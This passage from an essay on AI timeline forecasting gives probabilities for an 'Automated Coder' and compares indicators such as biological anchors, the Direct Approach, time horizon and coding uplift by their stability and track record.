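The overall forecasts are only slightly earlier than they were in April. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, gives a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, somewhat lower than the model's estimates. All these forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically possible, so regulation or a voluntary pause would delay the date. They also cover only the automation of programming, and AI would reach parity with humans in research later.

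Sample efficiency plays only a small, indirect part in this model. Lifland notes that the model implicitly assumes data will improve in proportion to algorithms. He guesses that modelling data separately would make his timelines a little longer, at least if synthetic data can't fully replace real data.

### Comparing the indicators

| Indicator | Stable definition | Length of series | Tested link to automated research | Record so far |
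|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency gap and rate | No, it changes with the comparison | None for language-model training | None | No dated forecast to check |
| Biological anchors | Yes for computation, no for horizon length | Long for chips and spending | None | Good on spending and chips, too slow on algorithms; median of 2052 now looks late |
| Direct Approach | Precise in theory, but depends on a poll about human judges | None for the amount of text judges need | None | Median of 2029 not yet due |
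| Time horizon | Fairly stable, though the tasks have changed | Since 2019 | Partial for programming, weak for judgement | Cotra's forecast for 2026 was too low; company data suggest slower progress on real tasks |
| Coding uplift | Clear, but mostly self-reported | About a year | Direct for programming | Too new to judge |

Time horizon has the best record of these, mainly because predictions based on it can be proved wrong within months. The AI Futures Project judges that progress has been about 70 to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, though it is assessing its own scenario. At 75% of the scenario's speed, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. Forecasts based on when models will match human learning efficiency can't yet be checked this way.

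That is a good reason to use time horizon and uplift to forecast automated programming over the next few years. It is a weaker reason to use these measures for research as a whole, since models still do badly on METR's judgement tasks and nobody knows how quickly they will improve. If models do badly because work that requires judgement offers few examples to learn from, sample efficiency could determine how long this last part of research takes to automate, even though it has been a poor guide to when programming would be automated.
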